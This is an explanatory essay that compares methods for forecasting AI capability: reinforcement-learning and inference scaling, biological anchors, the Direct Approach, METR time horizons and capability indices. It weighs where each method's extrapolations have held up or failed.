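He also argued that reinforcement learning helps mostly indirectly, by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. In one comparison, the trained model did somewhat better than its base model with answers of the same length, but it gained much more from using about 30 times as many tokens. Developers pay for training once, while the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer.

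Ord's argument depends on slopes that he read off charts, and OpenAI published the o1 charts without compute figures. He found a similar exchange rate when he compared o3 with GPT-5 on coding and science tests, but his training curves all come from AIME. His pessimism about reinforcement learning is therefore based on narrow evidence, and optimists rely on much the same evidence.

Critics replied that better methods could improve the rate. The results of Khatri and colleagues give this some support, since their larger model overtook the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. But for a fixed model and method, their S-curve eventually predicts smaller gains than Ord's straight line, because the gains stop at the ceiling.

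Other critics disputed Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled, and the faster fall in the loss of OpenAI's base models that began in 2026 supports them. Part of that improvement may come from better methods rather than more compute, but Ord's conclusion that inference compute was the only kind left to scale now looks wrong.

### More compute at the time of use

A developer can spend more compute on an answer by letting the model reason for longer or by running several attempts. Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the right answer, such as a program that checks proofs. They also help much more when the model already has a fair chance of succeeding on each one. Ten attempts raise a 10 per cent chance of success to 65 per cent, but a 0.01 per cent chance to only 0.1 per cent.

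Ord's rule of thumb is that letting a model use 100 times as much compute to answer often raises its score from 20 to 80 per cent on tests that require reasoning. He notes that some combinations of model and test level off earlier or improve more slowly. He reports a similar slope for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, which is the best evidence that the pattern extends to less familiar tasks. However, o3 already scored well on that test and gained much less from extra compute.

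These curves describe results that had already been measured. To test a scaling law for the compute a model uses when answering, researchers would have to forecast scores on an unfamiliar task before running the larger compute budgets. Ord's comparisons include no such forecast. Results from BoxNet, which was not in the training set, suggest that making one would be difficult. The table shows how often the Qwen model trained on mathematics and code solved a problem at least once.

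| Attempts | Problems solved | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | |
| 4 | 21.9% | 10.6 points |
| 16 | 30.3% | 8.4 points |
| 64 | 36.6% | 6.3 points |
| 256 | 47.6% | 11.0 points |
| 1,024 | 67.0% | 19.4 points |

Anyone who had stopped at 64 attempts would have expected the gains to keep shrinking, but they grew.

For the hardest problems, there may be no curve to extrapolate, as with the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve in any of its attempts. Such failures don't show that the model can't solve a problem. After 1,024 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, and at that rate another 1,024 attempts would very probably include a success.

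## Forecasts built on loss: biological anchors and the Direct Approach

Some forecasts use the growth of training compute to estimate the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They need a rule for inferring a model's ability from its training compute, and critics of scaling laws doubt that anyone has a good one. Biological anchors, a forecast from 2020, uses scaling laws only to estimate how much data a large model needs, and assumes that a large enough model would have the required ability. The Direct Approach, from 2023, tries to derive ability from the loss, so it is the better test of the criticism.

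### A price for long tasks

Comparisons between computers and brains are an old basis for forecasts. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec used the number of operations a brain performs per second to predict in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train such a system, not just to run it. Her main formula is

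training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", roughly a second of experience at human speed. Cotra's central estimate was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K × P^α is the number of data points a model of this size needs, and the constants K and α come from research on scaling laws.

H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each data point. Cotra defines it as how much data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change has made the model better or worse (quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*). Next-token prediction gives immediate feedback because the right token is already in the text. In running a company, it may take years to learn whether a decision was good.

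Cotra's median estimates ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so moving from one-second to one-year data points multiplies the compute by 31.5 million. She considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models with short horizons could probably handle customer service calls, but transformative work might need abilities that evolution shaped over generations lasting years.

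Loss doesn't appear in this formula. Its link to ability is the assumption that a model on the scale of the brain, with enough data at the right horizon, would be transformative. The horizon factor also accounts for the critics' worry about unfamiliar tasks. It adds compute for practice on long problems, on the assumption that practice on short ones is poor preparation. If skills learned on short problems carry over, the factor adds too much compute.

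Cotra combined short, medium and long horizons with three other biological comparisons, including one based on all the computation in the brains of our evolutionary ancestors. Epoch AI explains that she gave these six anchors a combined weight of 90 per cent and left 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

### What biological anchors got wrong

The horizon assumption was the first to be challenged. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concluded that it could not be used in practice to estimate the compute for transformative AI. Developers can do most of the training on short problems and only a little on long ones, so multiplying all the data by the longest horizon overstates the compute needed. Similarly, someone learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback within hours or days. Nobody knew how to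 divide a long task into short problems, or how to measure its horizon accurately.

Later models support this objection. *Beyond The Last Horizon* guessed in 2025 that training was perhaps 90 per cent next-token prediction and 9 per cent simple coding problems and short essays. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that by early 2026 AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours, and it uses this to rule out Cotra's shortest horizon. That doesn't quite follow, because those hours are a time horizon, which measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon measures how long training feedback takes. If training with short feedback produces models that can do long tasks, a short effective horizon looks more plausible.

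The same essay finds a much larger error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. She badly underestimated it, although she predicted spending on computing and its price fairly well. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had halved about every 16 months, and she assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Her median date for its arrival was around 2050, and she gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

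Effective compute, which counts more computing and better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that the model implied. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 54,000. A gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 22 years to close at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. The essay reports that John Crox put the newer growth figures into a successor model by Tom Davidson and got a date of about 2030.

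That recalculation brings the model into line with other forecasts. It doesn't show that Cotra's estimate of the required compute was right, which can't be tested until transformative AI exists. Karnofsky had defended the method as a source of rough limits in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Even rough limits depend on the inputs, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra's model was overconfident because it gave algorithmic progress a single value instead of a range.

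### How a judge tells a model from a person

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) sought a simpler forecast. They start from the idea that a model is competent at a task if its work can't be distinguished from a competent human's. For example, if an expert can't tell a model's software projects from a skilled programmer's, even by checking whether the programs work, the model can program. They use cross-entropy loss to estimate how hard it is to tell the model's work from the human's.

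Suppose an ideal judge reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. The judge starts with even odds and knows the exact probability of each next token under both hypotheses. If a person would write the next token with a probability of 20 per cent and the model with 16 per cent, seeing that token multiplies the odds in favour of a person by 20/16, or 1.25. On a logarithmic scale, this adds ln 1.25, or 0.22 nats of evidence.

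Some tokens point the other way, so what matters is the average. If *p* is the human probability of a token and *q* the model's, the average evidence per token of human text is

average of ln(p/q) = average of (−ln q) − average of (−ln p)

The first term on the right is the model's loss. The second is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is the irreducible loss. The difference is the reducible loss, so on average each token gives the judge that many nats of evidence. To reach odds of O to 1, the judge needs about

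tokens needed ≈ ln(O) / reducible loss

For odds of 100 to 1, ln(O) is 4.61. The Chinchilla formula gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.247 nats, so the judge needs about 19 tokens, roughly one sentence. With 100 times the compute, the reducible loss is 0.124 nats and the judge needs about 37 tokens.

Barnett and Besiroglu call this number the model's k-performance. In their example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to tell a chess program from a human grandmaster. Most games end sooner, so the program must play at about grandmaster level. By the same reasoning, a model whose text passes for an expert's over the length of a scientific paper can do the writing such a paper requires.

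The formula uses the reducible loss, which measures how fast evidence builds up only when a person wrote the text. When the model wrote it, the rate depends on what the model writes that people would not, which a scaling law doesn't measure. Suppose a model matches human text perfectly, except that about once in 1,000 tokens it produces a word no person would use. Its reducible loss is only 0.001 nats, so the formula gives about 4,600 tokens. But the first such word shows that the model wrote the text, and it appears after 1,000 tokens on average. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, raised a similar problem with rare but obvious signs, such as malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. He generally liked the approach and did not expect this to introduce much error.

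### The compute for a 5,000-token paper

A short scientific paper is about 5,000 tokens long. For the ideal judge to need that many tokens, the reducible loss has to fall to 4.61/5,000, or 0.00092 nats per token, about 1/270 of Chinchilla's.

Reaching a given loss with the least compute requires balancing model size against data. With the constants from 2022, the best split leaves 45 per cent of the reducible loss in the size term and 55 per cent in the data term. Solving each term gives 4 × 10^17 parameters and 1.3 × 10^21 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take 3 × 10^39 FLOP, compared with about 10^25 FLOP for the largest training run by 2023.

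In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the original data from a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They found that the 2022 constants did not fit these data well, and proposed

E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366

The change raises Chinchilla's predicted loss only slightly, from 1.94 to 1.97 nats. But it lowers the reducible part of that loss from 0.247 to 0.157 nats, so the judge needs 29 tokens instead of 19. Extending the formula to 5,000 tokens makes the difference much larger.

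| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 nats | 1.97 nats |
| Tokens the ideal judge needs for Chinchilla | 19 | 29 |
| Training text for 5,000-token performance | 1.3 × 10^21 tokens | 1.7 × 10^18 tokens |
| Training compute for 5,000-token performance | 3 × 10^39 FLOP | 2 × 10^36 FLOP |

The two answers differ by a factor of about 1,700, although both formulas describe the same models. Neither set of runs comes close to a reducible loss of 0.001 nats, so small differences in the exponents have a large effect when the formulas are extrapolated that far.

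The calculation also treats the fitted constant E as the true randomness of human text. If the true value were only 0.05 nats lower, for example because authors draw on information that these models can't use, each token would carry at least 0.05 nats of evidence whatever the compute, and the judge would never need more than about 92 tokens. A loss curve with a floor 0.05 nats lower could look much the same over the range of existing models.

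### Human judges and a median date of 2029

No real judge knows the exact probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore assume that people gain evidence more slowly than the ideal judge by a constant factor, the slowdown. If a person is 50 times slower, a text has to be 50 times longer before that person is equally sure. The formula becomes

tokens needed ≈ slowdown × ln(O) / reducible loss

Epoch AI used a median slowdown of 53, based on an internal poll. A person judging Chinchilla's text would then need about 1,000 tokens, which seems more realistic than 19. The compute for 5,000-token performance falls to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with the 2022 constants and 4 × 10^26 with the refit. The second figure is 40 times the largest run Epoch AI knew of in 2023. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives for training compute, developers would reach that amount in about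 three years.

So a guess about human judges lowers the requirement by roughly ten orders of magnitude. Epoch AI called the slowdown perhaps the most subjective number in the model, because it had no reliable data on how quickly trained people can tell real text from a model's. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown by having volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 per cent sure whether a person or a model wrote it, with rewards for speed and accuracy. The experiment would also test whether the slowdown is constant. Sempere doubted that it is, because people who knew they were too cautious could correct for that. He thought they were more likely to misread some of the evidence.

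Epoch AI's published forecast gives a range for each number. The required k-performance has an 80 per cent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, based on the length of a scientific paper. Epoch AI combined the resulting compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. It also adjusted the requirement to account for runs of up to 10^25 FLOP not having produced transformative AI. Because the method is meant to give an upper bound, Epoch AI also reduced the requirement's distance from 10^25 by two sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30.

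| Transformative AI by | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 57% |
| 2050 | 85% |
| 2100 | 91% |

The median date was 2029. These percentages look much more precise than the inputs allow. With the 2022 constants, required compute grows with roughly the 6.5th power of the number of tokens, so a text ten times as long needs about 3 million times the compute. If the slowdown and the required length are independent, Epoch AI's ranges for those two numbers alone produce an 80 per cent range for required compute that spans about 18 orders of magnitude before the adjustments. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised biological anchors for a distribution that spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude.

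They called their analysis speculative and said that nobody had yet tested the method empirically. Epoch AI also said that the output was not its authors' overall view of when transformative AI would arrive. The description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (April 2025) put Besiroglu's own expectation at 2045 or later.

### Whether the training text contains the task

The argument covers only tasks that people do in text similar to the training text. Epoch AI's threshold concerns scientific papers, but as Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge, the Chinchilla constants strictly apply only to the models and data used to estimate them.

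The earlier bound on unfamiliar text shows how much this could matter. If scientific papers make up 1 per cent of the training mix, the reducible loss on papers can be up to 100 times the average. If the ideal judge needs 5,000 tokens to detect a model on the whole mix, it might then need only 50 tokens of a paper. Real models would probably do much better than this worst case. A developer could avoid the problem by fitting a scaling law directly to scientific papers, if enough of them existed.

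The derivation behind the Direct Approach assumes that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics stay the same over time and that a long enough sample reveals them. Barnett and Besiroglu concede that real language isn't like this but consider the assumption a useful approximation. Sempere wondered whether it fails for texts that contain new scientific discoveries. A model could match past papers perfectly and still be unable to write next year's, because those will report facts that past papers don't contain.

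Much of the work behind a paper also happens outside the text. A chemist runs an experiment before writing down the result. A model without a laboratory could invent a plausible measurement, and a reader might not notice until somebody repeated the experiment. Barnett and Besiroglu let the judge use any tools and take unlimited time, which would catch such inventions. But a judge who repeats every experiment is much stricter than the reader to whom a slowdown of 53 applies.

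The published forecast is weakest where it substitutes a human judge for an ideal one. The claim that indistinguishable text shows competence is convincing when the judge is ideal, because such a judge could detect any flaw that mattered. A human judge may miss exactly the mistakes that make the work useless, such as one false step in a ten-page mathematical proof that reads well. The lower compute requirement assumes that the flaws people overlook don't matter, and the loss can't be used to check that assumption.

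### Predicting text and producing it

A model that matches people's loss can still be far less capable than they are, so the simpler method of comparing the two losses can't show when a model reaches human-level ability. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured how often people's first guess at the next token was right and, in a separate experiment, estimated their perplexity. In both, people did worse than even relatively small models such as the smallest commercial version of GPT-3, which was far less capable than people at most other things.

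The Direct Approach avoids this mistake by comparing the model's text with what people write, not with their guesses about what someone else will write next. The author of a paper knows the result of an experiment before writing the sentence that reports it, but a model has to predict the result from the sentences before it. Predicting human text as well as possible can therefore require more knowledge than any one author has.

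Training on human text therefore does not obviously limit a model to human ability. But even a model with greater ability would write papers of ordinary quality, including errors, if it imitated scientific papers perfectly. Such papers might still be transformative if they were sound and cost almost nothing, but perfect imitation gives no reason to expect work better than people's.

Barnett and Besiroglu call their result an upper bound because imitating people is a demanding way to become competent. A program can play Go superbly with moves that no person would choose, so an expert could easily tell it was a program. If another method can reach the same ability with less compute, the true requirement is lower than their estimate. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high as long as models that predict text one token at a time remained dominant.

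Reinforcement learning is one such method that needs less compute, at least for problems with answers that a program can check. It rewards right answers whether or not they look human, so it can make a model both better at mathematics and easier to tell apart from a human. The model's k-performance could then fall while its ability rises. The upper bound would still hold, but the number of indistinguishable tokens would be a poor measure of progress. No experiment supports Epoch AI's two-sevenths adjustment.

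The objection about missing tasks is more serious for the bound, because it could mean that no amount of the same training would be enough. Sempere summed up the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling law continuing and the other assumptions introducing little error. That description is fair, and it is a much weaker claim than a 57 per cent chance by 2030.

### Counting orders of magnitude

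In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler argument in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms added about as much again. Together, these would multiply effective compute by 10,000 over four years. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", which includes giving models tools and turning chatbots into agents that work independently. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by 2027 and considered AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

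The comparison with schoolchildren serves the same purpose as the judge in the Direct Approach, but without a formula. It assumes that equal multiples of compute bring roughly equal gains in ability. The following figures start from Chinchilla and use the 2022 constants.

| Effective compute | Reducible loss | Tokens the ideal judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.25 nats | 19 |
| 100 times as much | 0.12 nats | 37 |
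| 10,000 times as much | 0.06 nats | 74 |

The second step is half the size of the first in nats but twice the size in tokens. Neither measure shows how far the model has moved from a high-school student's ability towards a researcher's, so we can't tell from the loss curve whether the next jump in ability will match the last one.

Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed the essay as merely extending trend lines and said it confused benchmark scores with usefulness. They also doubted that inputs would keep growing, because companies were already using most of the good text available and customers wanted cheaper models more than larger ones. They estimated that transcribing all of YouTube would add much less than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. In their view, scaling might continue for another couple of orders of magnitude or might already be over, and there was virtually no chance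 that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

Scaling continued, and the loss of OpenAI's base models fell faster from 2026 than in the years before. Reinforcement learning also brought large gains in mathematics and coding. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected training on self-generated attempts to work well only in exceptional domains, though they named code as a possible one. Their doubts about the inputs have held up less well than their objection to inferring ability from compute. Aschenbrenner could be right about 2027 without refuting this objection, because gains of almost any size can be attributed to "unhobbling", which has no scaling law.

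*Will scaling work?* (Patel 2023) presents both sides as a debate between an invented believer and sceptic. The sceptic uses the Direct Approach to argue against its usual conclusion. If a model needs 10^35 FLOP to write a paper that passes for a person's, it also needs about 100,000 times more text than seems to exist. The believer replies that synthetic data and reinforcement learning will fill the gap, because a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts can learn from that success.

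The size of the sceptic's shortage depends heavily on how slow the judge is assumed to be. With the 2022 constants and odds of 100 to 1, a requirement of 10^35 FLOP corresponds to a judge only about five times slower than the ideal one. With Epoch AI's slowdown of 53, a 5,000-token paper requires about 900 trillion tokens of training text, roughly 60 times what Llama 3 used. The 2024 refit reduces this to about 32 trillion, roughly twice what Llama 3 used. The same argument can therefore produce either a 100,000-fold shortage or a twofold one, which would call for completely different forecasts.

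The sceptic also says that nobody had shown reinforcement learning improving a model's underlying abilities, and that people care about generality, not next-token prediction. Later results favour the believer on reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can check the answers, though gains in one subject carry over unevenly to others. The objection about generality still stands. The believer answers that benchmark scores had risen with scale, but the sceptic thinks many of the questions test memory. Patel himself tentatively gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the sceptic was right. These were personal judgements, not calculations from a loss curve.

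## Forecasts built on task results: time horizons and capability indices

Some forecasts don't use loss, so the complaint about perplexity doesn't apply to them. Forecasters record how well successive models do on a set of tasks, fit a trend and extend it. But the trend describes only the tasks someone chose to measure, and nearly all of those have answers a program can check.

### Task length in human time

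The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave both people and AI models 170 tasks, which take a person between about a second and about 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. The people were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task, *t*, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, or an estimate where METR had no such times.

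For each model, the team fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50 per cent, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so a model that has a one-hour horizon and succeeds on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks should succeed on 20 per cent of five-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work unattended.

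The team plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95 per cent confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than the horizon of any one model, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises all the horizons together.

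Neither compute nor loss appears in the line. Extending it means assuming that whatever drove progress will keep doing so at the same pace.

### Doubling times and the end of the scale

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The doubling time now depended heavily on the starting date of the fitted trend. The last column of the table shows how long each trend would take to rise from a 16-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one, roughly a person's working year.

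| Line fitted to models since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.7 years |

On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

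METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR then estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

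Forecasters who use the trend have to extend it well past this limit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects when horizons will reach a working year. Like METR, it leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, so its projection extends the fitted line over a further 125-fold increase in horizon. Its error bands reflect the choice of models but not of tasks.

METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports the main figures second-hand in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. A forum post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*,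 predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute, but there was little sign of a slowdown by November.

### Whether all doublings are equal

METR's curve treats each doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could take any shape as long as it never fell. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

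For this reason, some of the growth since 2024 may look more impressive than it was. The horizon rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, and much of that gain fell within the flat stretch. But the horizon then doubled at least four times in a little over a year, reaching 16 hours or more with Mythos Preview, and all of those doublings lie beyond the flat stretch.

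Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they explicitly define a horizon as the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on tasks *drawn from a particular distribution*. The same model therefore has a different horizon on a different distribution, just as its held-out loss depends on the choice of text. Kwa and colleagues found evidence that horizons can differ by a large factor between kinds of work, and between groups of people timed on the tasks.

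### One index for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, it uses item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that jointly estimates test takers' ability and the tests' difficulty.

In a simple capability index, the log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. If model A scores 50 per cent on an easy test and model B scores 73 per cent, B's ability is one unit higher. If B scores 50 per cent on a harder test and model C scores 73 per cent, C is one unit above B and therefore two above A, although A and C never took the same test. Such an index can keep rising after individual benchmarks become too easy.

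Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI's index, which uses a different mixture of public and internal tests, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. These steady rates are evidence that progress in one year resembles progress in the next. They are harder to interpret than METR's horizons because a point on either index does not correspond to any particular task.

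Forecasters therefore convert points into task lengths. Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, almost the same as METR's figure since 2023. The two figures are not fully independent, because the conversion comes from models in METR's own sample. Where METR has no tasks long enough to check the conversion, using it is a further extrapolation. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

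### The best score at a given amount of compute

Another approach uses compute but still leaves out loss. In an observational scaling law, researchers relate compute to task scores across models that others have already trained, often by quite different methods. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, cite Ruan and colleagues (2024) for this approach and for the finding that a few underlying factors often account for most of the variation in scores across benchmarks. Three factors accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation among the models that Zhang and colleagues studied, but only one of them clearly rose with pretraining compute.

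To allow for differences in later training, Zhang and colleagues fitted the upper edge of the scores, the level that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log C))

The curve has a floor of y₀ and a ceiling of y₀ + L. At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted edge is 54 per cent on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard contest problems, and 83 per cent on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

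They sorted the models by date into four periods, ending in March 2025, and used the edge from each period to predict the next. If the edge doesn't move, about 2 per cent of the later models should score above it. The share was within two percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks, those covering general knowledge, advanced science and several kinds of reasoning. Too many of the later models scored above the predicted edge on MATH Lvl 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

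This is good evidence that the edge moves slowly on some tests. It is weaker evidence about larger models, because Zhang and colleagues compared only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods. Including compute also helped less than one might expect, lowering the average error in the share of models below the edge from 3.6 percentage points with a flat line to 2.2 with the S-curve.

Over a longer period, the drift in mathematics was very large. In a separate fit by model size and date, the upper edge for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Lvl 5 from the start to the end of the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Newer models of that size usually learn from more text, so compute rose as well, but the study attributes the shift in mathematics to better methods. A forecaster using the old edge would have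 greatly underestimated the later models on the kind of problem that reinforcement learning improves most.

### Messy tasks and reliable success

METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically. Ord pointed out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so the time-horizon trend might not hold for work that is hard to score.

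Kwa and colleagues had looked for signs of this. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, which is encouraging for forecasters. If a model's horizon on messy work is an eighth as long as on cleaner work and doubles at the same rate, it is three doublings behind, a delay of only a year if each doubling takes four months.

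However, the messier half consisted of tasks that a program could score, so this result doesn't cover work where people have to judge quality. METR's November update included some of that work. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none useful, according to MIT Technology Review, as cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

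The failure to design a single useful test matters a great deal for predictions that AI will soon run its own research, but it doesn't show how long the failure will last. Scores on ARC-AGI also stayed near zero before rising quickly.

In 2025, the task lengths at which models succeeded 80 per cent of the time were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons. Both horizons doubled at about the same rate, every 204 days at 80 per cent success and every 207 days at 50 per cent. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons at 95 per cent success or higher.

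Horizons at higher success rates might be much shorter. Suppose an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, so its success rate halves with every 16 hours of task length. It would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR measured a wider gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons than this calculation implies. A 50 per cent horizon can be very useful when failures do little harm and are easy to spot, but it's a poor guide when one mistake can do serious harm.

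### Results from work inside AI companies

OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks provide a check based on real work. The figures published in November 2026 show that agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At success rates in that range, the length of task agents could complete had more than doubled in seven months. Naam had read OpenAI's first such figures, published in September, as showing no progress during the year, but the November figures make that reading hard to maintain.

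Naam's newer argument is about the 80 per cent horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. He estimates that it is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Projections from the capability index are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those projections imply.

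Part of the gap depends on whose working time is measured. When METR tested models on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results matched the contractors' times. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the work, converting them to contractor time would shrink the 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam mentions a possible tenfold difference of this kind and reasonably notes that it doesn't explain the whole gap.

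Both readings of OpenAI's data can be right, because agents can get much better at long tasks that they used to fail while remaining unreliable on short ones. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons had grown together on METR's suite, but they may not do so on real work. A single trend for "AI research" would also hide large differences between types of work, and OpenAI calls the help it gets from agents "jagged".

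### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Many forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks, including the median expert on panels run by the Forecasting Research Institute. A METR researcher describes doing so in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. When she made her forecasts in early 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month, she felt that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

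Her experience shows the danger of relying on a long trend after the pace has changed. The longer series contains more data, but much of it describes models trained with older methods. If a forecaster uses only the recent models, though, a few of them can determine the slope.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite error in AI 2027, a scenario it published in 2025. It expected AI to speed up AI research so much that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. The project called METR's benchmark the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

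AI progress soon fell behind the scenario's forecasts. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, commenters noted in August 2025 that GPT-5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, while the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve reached 4 hours by the end of that year. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, was about 75 per cent, compared with the scenario's forecast of 85 per cent for that month. According to Naam, the scenario's chart showed AI completing tasks that take months by late 2026. METR's November figure was about a week.

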